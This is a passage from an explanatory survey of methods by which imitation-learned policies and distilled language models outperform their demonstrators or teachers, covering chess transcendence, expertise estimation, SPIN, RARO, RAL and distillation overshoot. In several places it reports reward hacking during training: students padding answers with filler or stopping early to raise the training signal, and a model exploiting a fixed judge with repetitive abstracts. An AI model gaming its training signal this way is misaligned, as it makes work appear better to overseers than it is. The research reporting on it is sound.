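Memarrast and colleagues note that their approach assumes decision-makers mean well and their errors are mostly noise. If all the decisions are seriously unfair, a classifier can dominate them all and still be unfair. They add that when people can state the right trade-off, optimising it directly is better.

They also help interpret percentages like the cursor study's 78%. Two demonstrations can't strictly dominate each other, so if a policy dominates 78% of demonstrations, at most 22% of demonstrators could dominate that many. The real share may be far smaller, because in many pairs of people, each is better at something.

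### Different behaviour for different people

When demonstrators disagree about priorities, a single behaviour may not be able to dominate them all. Suppose one driver has costs of (5,13) and another has (13,5), and the car's two costs again add up to 17. No single behaviour can then beat both drivers on both costs. But if the car drives at (4.5,12.5) on half its trips and at (12.5,4.5) on the other half, the first kind of trip beats the first driver and the second kind beats the second driver.

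*Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. The method pairs the policy's runs with the demonstrations using optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections with the least total mismatch, and trains the policy on those pairs. The goal is for the policy's whole range of results to be at least as good as the demonstrators' under many different rewards. In the example, this holds for any non-negative weights because each demonstration is paired with its own drive from the policy. On a particular trip, a passenger may still get the kind of drive they like less.

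*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, starts with an existing policy and rankings of its sampled behaviour by several people. The method moves probability from one behaviour to another only if everybody ranks the second at least as high. Suppose a policy produces A, B and C equally often, and one person ranks them A, B, C from best to worst while another ranks them B, A, C. Both put C last, so the policy can drop C and produce A and B half the time each. This leaves neither person worse off on average under any reward that fits their ranking. The policy can't shift probability between A and B, because the two people disagree about which is better.

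In the test, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach a goal by a short path. One also wanted it to avoid certain grey areas, and the other didn't care about them. The starting policy was cloned from demonstrations reflecting both preferences, and the learner had no access to those demonstrations. The table shows the change in average reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward.

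| Method | First person | Second person | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the two true rewards combined | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play on preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| The new method | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only the new method improved results for both people. Self-play had the larger gain when both counted equally, but it made the second person worse off. The new method measures improvement against the starting clone, so it isn't guaranteed to beat the best original demonstration. It also depends on agreement between people, and can't change the policy at all if two people rank every behaviour in opposite orders.

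## Human demonstrators pooled so that individual errors cancel

The methods so far outperformed their demonstrators by using extra information, such as the signs of the features or a ranking. Another way is to pool many demonstrators. If they are all trying to do the same thing and each goes wrong in different places, taking the most common choice in each situation may work better than copying any one person. A program can find that choice from recordings alone, without a reward or an adversary.

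Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when pooling succeeds in *Transcendence*. They define transcendence as earning a higher average reward than the best of the people who supplied the training data. This is harder than beating the average demonstrator, but easier than beating the best single performance, since even the best person's performance varies.

### Why a perfect copy isn't enough

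Suppose k chess players contribute equally to the recordings, and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. A model that learns to predict the next move, with unlimited data, ends up with the average of these probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so the model's reward R is the average of the players' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

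A policy that copies the crowd perfectly therefore performs exactly as well as the average demonstrator, so it cannot outperform the best one. Matching the crowd's feature expectations has the same limit, as in the earlier example with three drivers.

### Turning the copy into a vote

The model can do better if it doesn't sample moves with the probabilities it learned. Programs that generate text or moves usually have a setting called the temperature, τ. A common version raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the most probable move takes all the probability, which amounts to a vote among the players in that position. (Zhang and colleagues' proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

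Suppose three players each play perfectly in one kind of position (openings, middlegames or endgames) and move at random in the other two. All three kinds are equally common, and every position has four legal moves, only one of which is good. Each player then finds the good move with probability (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2. In any given position, one player knows the good move and the other two guess, so a policy that copies their pooled moves also plays the good move with probability 1/2, and each bad move with probability 1/6.

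The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature. In the last column, the two non-specialists always choose the same tempting bad move instead of guessing, which reduces each player's own success rate to 1/3.

| Temperature | Good moves if mistakes are random | Good moves if mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 6% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

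If the players' mistakes are random, the vote is always right even though no player is right more than half the time, but if they make the same mistakes, the vote is always wrong and does worse than every player.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of the case in the middle column. If each expert is perfect on one part of the problem and random on the rest, and the test covers at least two of the parts, then every sufficiently low temperature gives transcendence. They also show that a single player can be enough. A player who knows the best move but plays at random 40% of the time still makes the best move more often than any other, so a low-temperature copy of that player never errs. More generally, low temperatures give transcendence exactly when always choosing the copy's most probable move would beat the best expert.

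These results treat each decision separately and assume that we know how every expert would act in every situation. The second assumption soon fails in chess, because most positions in a database are unique after about 15 moves and so have only one recorded move. A model can estimate how experts would vote in such a position only by generalising from similar ones.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. Each network learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to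 1500.

Each network then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers had rated through games against bots of known strength. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the network with a limit of 1000 played at a rating of about 1450, and the one with a limit of 1300 played at about 1500. Their advantage over those limits disappeared at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts. On an ordinary Elo-type scale, a player rated 1450 scores about 93% against a player rated 1000. The ratings are approximate because they come from games against a program instead of people, but only a very large error in the scale could account for the gap.

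Most of the improvement seems to come from avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-limit network played at low temperature and compared each of its moves with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, and in some positions the gain exceeded five percentage points. The network also chose Stockfish's top move more often, up from 22.6% of the time to 29.6%, which is still far from strong play.

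Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues built Maia, a family of nine chess networks meant to play like humans of different strengths. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they write that each version plays above the level of the people it learned from. They compare playing the 1100 version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes average out.

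#### Why the strongest group gained nothing

The network with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data wasn't diverse enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

They checked this by measuring how much players disagreed. For each of about 3,000 common positions in each dataset, they computed the entropy of the recorded moves, scaled from 0 if everyone makes the same move to 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. Average entropy fell as the rating limit rose, so the strongest group's moves varied least.

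This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Entropy also rises when players choose between equally good openings, and the measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. There were also only three datasets, and skill and diversity changed together across them. Alternatively, a small network playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever it learns from. Training the same network on much stronger players would help separate the two explanations.

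Zhang and colleagues varied diversity by itself in an artificial task. Five simulated experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Language models also answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at low temperatures, but the study didn't compare them with the people whose writing they were trained on, so this result doesn't show that the models outperformed those people.

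### Three ways to combine what people know

A vote wastes expertise if only one person in the crowd knows the answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes voting, which it calls skill denoising, from two other ways of pooling knowledge. In skill selection, the model follows whoever knows the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

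Selection can work even at temperature 1, because it does not assume that everyone contributes equally in every situation. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 50% on a test split equally between the two subjects. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a model that copies the mixture perfectly scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

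Abreu and colleagues prove that for a copy of two experts a and b to beat both, the following average over the test questions x must be positive:

E[ (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, and g is the share of the data on that question that comes from that expert. The condition means that experts must tend to write more about the things they know better than the other expert does. It is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is better at everything and writes more about everything, the condition holds, but no mixture of the two can beat that expert.

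#### An invented world

The experiments used a network of facts with the structure of a real database but fictional names. Each simulated expert wrote paragraphs based on its own version of the facts, which contained some errors. Abreu and colleagues trained language models on these paragraphs and tested how many true facts the models could complete.

For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a random wrong answer for each of the rest. With 100 experts, a model that always chose its most probable answer got over 80% right. The correct answer is usually the most common one, even without a majority, because about 20 experts give it while the other 80 scatter across many wrong answers. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%.

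To study selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert some topics to know well. They also varied how strongly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfect even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to their own topics.

Generalisation was harder. One expert might know which town a person comes from and another which country the town is in, while the test asks for the person's country. The experts made no errors in this experiment, so the only difficulty was combining their knowledge. After training on 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both steps, a model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised accuracy to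 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing it out turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each step.

| Way of combining | Diversity the data needs |
|---|---|
| Denoising | People make different mistakes on the same questions |
| Selection | People know different subjects, and write mostly about those |
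| Generalisation | The examples combine facts in many ways and phrase them in varied words |

The fictional names ensured that the model couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. The researchers also chose how the experts erred, so the results show what each kind of diversity can do but not how much of it real writing contains. The taxonomy also omits what the researchers call skill discovery, where a model finds something that doesn't follow from combining its sources. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

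### Estimating who is good at what

A vote counts a novice and a grandmaster equally. If the recordings show who made each one, a learner can try to estimate how much each person's choices are worth. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called ILEED. It assumes that a demonstrator with expertise ρ, between 0 and 1, chooses action a in state s with probability

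ρ · π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions)

where π\* is the optimal policy. With four actions and an expertise of 0.8, the demonstrator takes the best action 85% of the time and each other action 5% of the time. Expertise can vary from state to state, depending on how well the person's estimated skills fit those the state requires.

ILEED looks for the policy and the levels of expertise that together make the recordings most probable. It then uses the estimated policy π\* without the noise. With every demonstrator's expertise set to 1, the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

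Beliaev and colleagues write that the learned policy can outperform even the best demonstrator. The direct evidence comes from a simulated task made of three small games. Each of the three demonstrators was skilled at one game. In the other two, each demonstrator acted well with the probability shown in the table's left column and otherwise acted at random.

| Chance of acting well outside own game | Best demonstrator's reward | ILEED's reward |
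|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED outperformed the best demonstrator when the demonstrators had large, complementary weaknesses, like the three chess players in the earlier example. With better demonstrators, it did slightly worse than the best of them.

The tests with real people gave weaker evidence. Six people of varying skill had recorded a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. Averaged over different selections of these recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of behavioural cloning. When both used all the recordings, they tied at 78%. Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with other algorithms on this task, not with the six people. On human chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players correctly by skill, but the researchers didn't expect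 it to learn to play well and weren't testing how well it played.

#### People who want slightly the wrong thing

ILEED treats every mistake as a random action, but people also err by valuing the wrong things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) therefore introduces a successor, IRLEED, which models both each demonstrator's imprecise choices and their biased idea of the reward. Demonstrator i acts on the reward weights θ + εᵢ, where θ holds the true weights shared by all demonstrators and εᵢ is that person's bias. IRLEED estimates θ and the biases together, then looks for a good policy under the estimated θ.

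In simulations with three demonstrators who had both flaws, a learner that practised in the environment earned 1.55 times the best demonstrator's return at balancing a pole and 1.28 times at landing a spacecraft. When learning from recordings alone on the landing task, ILEED earned only 0.84 times the best demonstrator's return, while a version of IRLEED earned 1.34 times. The best pole-balancing demonstrator scored 260, compared with 500 for an unflawed one, which left plenty of room for improvement. The simulated biases were also likely to differ between demonstrators because they came from separate random networks.

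Beliaev and Pedarsani also added recordings of skilled human players to those of a trained agent in two Atari games. In Q\*bert, this raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, even though training on the human recordings alone gave only 1,087. This suggests that data that trains a poor policy alone can still help when combined with other data. But they did not compare IRLEED's scores with the players' own, so it remains unclear whether the method can outperform the best of a group of human players.

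### Mistakes that many people share

The value of a larger crowd depends on how far its errors go together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for N voters who are each right with probability p, where ρ now stands for the average correlation between two voters' results. The variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

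If 100 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the share who are right has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the majority is seldom wrong. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 22 points and the majority is often wrong. Adding a million more voters would reduce the standard deviation only to about 21.9 points.

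A majority vote can even have a higher error rate than its average member, though never more than twice as high, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Suppose 51 of 101 people make the same mistake in a fifth of all situations, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The average person is then wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

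Language models can share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models outvoting better ones may explain some of that shortfall, and this can happen even without shared errors.

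Chess players also share mistakes, but apparently not most of their worst ones. Anderson and colleagues report that when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. When the prediction is correct, the blunder is the network's most likely move, so the vote would repeat it. If the figure is not much above 25%, the vote would avoid most such blunders.

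Giving skilled people more votes won't always solve the problem. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found common chess positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. In the paper's examples, the player has a forced win, and a blunder leads to a draw at worst. A method that assigned each player a single level of expertise would give more weight to the wrong players in those positions.

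A learner can sometimes overcome a shared mistake if some people make it more often than others. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, every demonstrator's poor actions came from the same half-trained policy. In the hardest test, that policy supplied most of the recorded actions, so a simple vote would generally have favoured its actions. Their method, which exploits the differences between demonstrators, still scored 5,932 with a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 1,377 for ILEED. Their method also trained in the environment and ILEED did not, so the gap isn't due only to how the two methods model mistakes.

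### What makes an action a mistake

A program can hold a vote without knowing the reward, but judging whether the vote improved on the voters requires knowing it. Suppose the reward in the three-player example is reversed, so that the supposedly good move is the only bad one. If the non-specialists guess, each player and the copy still score 50%, but the vote scores zero. The earlier proof that no learner can guarantee an improvement if the reward might be reversed therefore applies to voting too. Voting relies on the better action being more common than any single worse one, rather than on known signs.

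In chess this is often plausible, because both players want to win and the result shows who won. On the road it is less clear. If three drivers in ten slow down for cyclists and the rest don't, a majority vote produces a policy that doesn't slow down. Whether this corrects excessive caution or removes the best driving in the data depends on how much the cyclists' safety counts.

Estimating each person's bias doesn't reveal a bias that everyone shares. In IRLEED's model, behaviour depends on the sum of the true reward θ and person i's bias εᵢ, so adding the same amount to everyone's bias and subtracting it from the true reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. The practical version of the method penalises large biases, so it tends to treat a shared bias as part of the reward. If all the drivers undervalue cyclists' safety to the same degree, the learned reward will undervalue it by that amount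 too.

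## Language models trained by a teacher or against an opponent

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually begin with behavioural cloning of good answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Syed and Schapire's game is hard to apply here, because nobody can define a good answer by listing a few features and whether each makes an answer better or worse. Researchers have instead trained models against an opponent that detects differences between their answers and the demonstrations, or trained them to bring their token probabilities closer to those of a teacher model.

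Both approaches aim only to match a source, yet some students have passed their teachers.

### A model that plays against its earlier self

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a fine-tuned model and the answers it trained on. Each round of their method, SPIN, has three steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts.
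2. A new copy of the model trains to make the recorded answers more probable, and the current model's answers less probable, than they were before.
3. The copy becomes the current model.

In game terms, the new copy is trained to distinguish the recorded answers from those of its opponent, the previous version. It classifies an answer as recorded if the ratio of its own probability for that answer to the previous version's is high.

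Chen and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, one round changes an answer's probability from p_old to

p_new ∝ p_old · (p_data / p_old)ˢ

Here p_data is the answer's probability in the recorded data, s is the step size, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the better one appears 80% of the time in the data but only 50% of the time in the model's output. With s = 1/2, three rounds raise the model's figure to 67%, 74% and 77%. At 80% the ratio is 1 and the updates have no further effect. The model stops changing only when it matches the data, so it still gives the worse answer 20% of the time.

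SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, although the model had already trained on the same data. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, after which the gains shrank towards zero. After two rounds, the model outscored a version trained on about 62,000 extra comparisons judged by GPT-4.

SPIN therefore got more out of the demonstrations than fine-tuning had, but this doesn't show that it outperformed the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues describe the target as human data, but OpenAI's models produced the dialogues in this experiment, and SPIN was compared with other training methods, not with those models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the trained model can perform.

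### Critics that look for the expert's answer

Many collections of good answers don't include the reasoning behind them, so a model that reasons before it answers has no reasoning to copy, and countless routes could lead to the same answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains such a model through a game called RARO. A policy writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A critic then sees that answer next to the expert's, without labels, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, the policy gets 1 if the critic picks wrongly, and each gets a fraction of 1 for a tie. One network plays both roles and learns by reinforcement learning.

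RARO resembles generative adversarial imitation, but its critic compares answers in pairs and writes out its reasoning before deciding. A critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess once the policy's answers resemble the expert's, which makes the rewards noisy. RARO's critic can also declare a tie, and removing this option lowered accuracy on a maths test from 41.3% to 38.6%. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the critic was no longer trained on old answers, probably because it forgot tricks that the policy had used before.

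Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations that include reasoning. Because their critic might learn only to recognise the expert's style, their method, R-AIRL, sorts attempts by their answers. An attempt that reaches the expert's answer counts as good even if the policy wrote it. Attempts with other answers count as bad, as do deliberately damaged copies of the expert's reasoning. The expert's answer serves as a rough check of correctness. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test, counting the best of its three versions in each. Its highest reported score on school maths problems was 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning the same model.

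Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use separate models for the policy and the judge, so the judge can be much larger than the policy. In their method, RAL, the judge receives one answer at a time and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference collection. That probability is the policy's only reward.

The table compares RARO and RAL with fine-tuning on the same answers and with reinforcement learning that uses a program to check each answer. All figures are the percentage of answers that were correct.

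| Method and task | Fine-tuning | Game | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, combining four numbers to make 24 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, general maths problems | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RAL, multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| RAL, writing code for an arithmetic puzzle | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| RAL, working out chemical formulas | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

A learned judge can do better than a perfect checker. A checker gives every wrong answer the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from a question on which all its attempts fail. Bou and colleagues' judge tended to score near misses higher than other wrong answers. They also trained RAL for longer than the checker-based policies, which may also have helped. Fine-tuning was still clearly the best method on the chemical formulas, where the model may have had less need to reason.

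#### Did they beat the experts?

None of these results shows a model outperforming the source of its demonstrations. The reference answers in the table are meant to be correct, so a policy can at best equal them.

Poetry leaves room to improve on the experts, and Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare their model's poems with the experts'. RARO's largest model won 25.0% of the comparisons and lost the rest. It still did far better than the other methods, including fine-tuning, which won 5.9%.

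RAL came closest in a test with abstracts of research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. People who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real abstract and a generated one, and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time for RAL's abstracts, compared with 44% before RAL training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the three commercial models tested. If the generated abstracts were indistinguishable from real ones, people would be wrong 50% of the time, and the 55% result is within the 9-point margin of error of that. Five language-model judges were wrong only 35% of the time on average.

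The comparison also tested which abstract looked generated rather than which proposal was better. RAL's model became very good at imitating abstracts of funded research, but it saw only a title, so it had to invent the preliminary findings.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts using a fixed judge, which they had told to expect biomedical papers. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When they trained the judge alongside the model, almost all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied. Training the judge prevented this reward exploitation, but it did so by pulling the model back towards the references.

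### A student that passes its teacher and falls back

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts. At each position, a teacher model supplies its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training therefore stops changing the student once it matches the teacher, just as SPIN stops changing its model once the model matches the data.

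Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Teacher* that a student can outperform its teacher partway through training, then lose some of that lead. They tested small models on simulated household tasks described in text, such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. A Gemma student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8% during training, then fell to 73.7% by the end. Its much larger teacher's rate was 68.9%. Nine of eleven runs, covering several kinds of distillation, showed the same rise and fall, which they call distillation overshoot.

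Their explanation is that distillation both repairs the student's bad decisions and erodes good ones that the teacher is less likely to make, but at different speeds. In the apple task, the probability that a Qwen student would go to the microwave rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87, while the probability that it would then heat the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58. The teacher gave heating the apple a probability of only 0.076, so further imitation would reduce the student's probability much more.

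#### Two decisions

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The student gets them right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, so it succeeds with probability p₁p₂. Distillation changes each probability at the rate

r · p(1 − p)(q − p)

where q is the teacher's probability of getting that decision right and r measures how strongly training affects it.

Suppose the teacher gets each of two decisions right 83% of the time, for a success rate of 0.83² = 68.9%. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. If r is 0.025 for the first decision and 1 for the second, the student improves to nearly 83% on the second decision before its accuracy on the first has changed much. Its success rate peaks at 82.0%, close to 0.99 × 0.83. Its accuracy on the first decision then slowly declines to 83%, and its success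 rate settles at the teacher's 68.9%.

The gap between student and teacher shrinks throughout training, so the training loss doesn't show when performance starts to fall. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' bound, under which the amount by which a learner can outperform its demonstrator is limited by its matching error.

Zhong and colleagues chose the two rates for illustration, and the fortyfold difference between them is large, but the overshoot doesn't depend on it. With equal rates, success would still peak at between 73% and 74%, because the factor p(1 − p) makes a nearly certain decision slow to change. The model overshoots only if the student starts out better than the teacher on at least one of the two decisions.

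The measurements fit this account in most respects. Before its peak, the Qwen student's gains summed to the equivalent of 188.7 of the 274 test tasks, and its losses to 7.3. After the peak, its gains summed to 85.7 and its losses to 100.7.

One finding fits the two-decision model less well. The successful actions that the Gemma student took more readily than its teacher had a median probability of only 0.002 before training. The student in the two-decision model has its strength from the start, but the Gemma student seems to have acquired most of these habits during distillation, and the two-decision model doesn't explain how.

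*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible source of the student's improvement. On maths problems, distilled students did much better than the original model when each had a few attempts, but the original largely caught up when allowed up to 1,024. Distillation had mostly made the student more likely to do things it could already do occasionally.

#### Does the student end up at the teacher's level?

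Zhong and colleagues also tested their students on online shopping and simulated science experiments. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the Qwen student scored 53.3% to its teacher's 52.2%, while the Gemma student and its teacher both scored 56.0%. Both students' averages are close to the theoretical resting point, where the student matches the teacher, although results for individual tasks ranged from 7 points below the teacher to 5 above.

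Distillation doesn't always work this well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest of four teachers produced the weakest student, which stayed near 2% on a maths competition. This teacher tended to support the student's wrong attempts more than its correct ones.

Students also exploited the way the training signal was averaged over tokens. If a wrong answer has a total score of −10 over 100 tokens, its average is −0.1. Adding 900 tokens of neutral filler raises the average to −0.01 without correcting the answer. Some students learned to pad their answers this way, and others learned to stop after a safe opening sentence. In both cases the training signal improved while accuracy collapsed. Wang and colleagues stopped this by limiting the influence of extreme token scores.

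### Keeping the gain with a record of success

Stopping training when success peaks would prevent overshoot, but finding the peak requires measuring success, and different types of task peak at different times. The Gemma student's success at tasks that involved looking at objects peaked after 15 updates and then fell from 74.2% to 28.0%, while its success at heating and cooling tasks peaked after 30 updates, with no similar drop afterward.

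Zhong and colleagues' method, SPOD (Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation), protects individual actions instead. An action qualifies if the student's attempt succeeded and the teacher gives the action a lower probability than the student does. For these actions, SPOD does not use the teacher's probabilities and raises the student's probability whenever it drops below one half. It applies the usual distillation to all other actions.

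Raising the probability without ignoring the teacher would push the student in two directions at once. In a simple model with one decision, when the teacher gives the successful action a probability of 0.16, the student only reaches 0.4, but it reaches 0.5 if it ignores the teacher. On the household tasks, the Gemma student finished at 72.6% with the floor alone, 87.0% when it only ignored the teacher on protected actions, and 88.9% with both.

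| Student and task | Teacher | Ordinary distillation, best point | Ordinary distillation, end | SPOD, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, household | 80.0% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, shopping | 34.1% | 44.0% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, science | 42.4% | 44.4% | 41.3% | 55.9% |
| Gemma, household | 68.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma, shopping | 38.0% | 44.3% | 40.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemma, science | 61.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 61.7% |

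Averaged over three training runs, SPOD finished above the teacher in all six cases. The gains were large in the first five but only 0.6 points in the last, where ordinary distillation had never overtaken the teacher.

The success record allows the gain to last. The teacher's probabilities can show that student and teacher disagree, but not which of them is right. A record of which attempts succeeded gives some evidence about that, though it's crude because a successful attempt can include useless actions, and SPOD may protect those too.

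The success record alone was enough for the Qwen student to beat the teacher. When Zhong and colleagues trained the student by reinforcement learning on that record, with no teacher, it scored 85.2%, 42.8% and 52.8% on the three kinds of task, well above the teacher each time. SPOD, which also uses the teacher, scored another 5.5 points higher on average and took about a quarter of the computing time.

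### Betting that the teacher's improvement continues

A student can also aim past the teacher without seeing which attempts succeed. Suppose the teacher is an improved version of some earlier model. If its training made an answer more probable, the answer is probably good, and perhaps it should be more probable still. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, build a distillation method on this idea. They define an implicit reward for giving answer y to question x:

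r(x,y) = ln [ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π\* is the teacher and π_ref is a reference model, ideally the teacher before its improvement. An answer that the teacher gives four times as often as the reference has a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39. The student π maximises

λ · (average reward) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ is a scaling factor. When λ = 1, this is ordinary distillation. The KL term is the student's average of ln π − ln π_ref, so the reference cancels out and what remains is the negative of the gap between student and teacher. For any λ, the best policy is

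π ∝ π_ref · (π\* / π_ref)^λ

This is SPIN's formula with the teacher in place of the data. If the reference gives the better of two answers 50% of the time and the teacher gives it 80% of the time, the student's target is 80% at λ = 1, 85% at 1.25 and 89% at 1.5. SPIN with a step size of 1.25 would also reach 85% in its first round, but the next round would start from there and fall to 79%, and later rounds would settle at 80%. Yang and colleagues keep the reference fixed, so their student settles above 80% when λ is greater than 1.

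Extrapolating beyond the teacher may move the policy in the wrong direction. If the teacher's training had lowered the probability of the better answer from 50% to 20%, a factor of 1.25 would lower it to 15%. T-REX involved a similar risk because it relied on a learned reward to score play better than any in its training data.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on competition maths and programming. In most tests, they made the teachers by improving copies of the student with reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores.

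| Test | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Scaling factor 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, teacher trained for 500 steps | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Maths, teacher trained for 1,200 steps | 51.9% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Programming, teacher trained for 300 steps | 61.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Programming, teacher trained for 1,200 steps | 63.1% | 62.9% | 64.3% |
| Maths, much larger teacher | 59.7% | 42.6% | 45.3% |

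Ordinary distillation again ended within about half a point of a same-sized teacher. With a factor of 1.25, the student beat the teacher by between 0.3 and 2 points. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the first maths teacher only to 46.9%, still below the student's 48.0%, which suggests that the student wasn't ahead just because that teacher hadn't finished learning. But the lead in maths nearly disappeared against the teacher trained for 1,200 steps.

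A factor of 1.5 made training unstable and could lower scores. Yang and colleagues think the student may have exploited the implicit reward, since some tokens have very high ratios for reasons unrelated to quality. The students' answers also grew longer, which may be due to a bias in the reward. Extrapolation helped with the much larger teacher, but the student remained more than 14 points behind it.

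The method also uses outside information. The same-sized teachers had trained with programs that checked their answers, and comparing each teacher with an earlier version of itself gives the student some of what the teacher learned from that training.

### When the teacher is the weaker model

So far, the lasting gains have come with either a success signal or an assumption that extrapolation would work. Weak-to-strong training seems to contradict this, because a strong model learns only from a weaker model's answers and still outperforms it.

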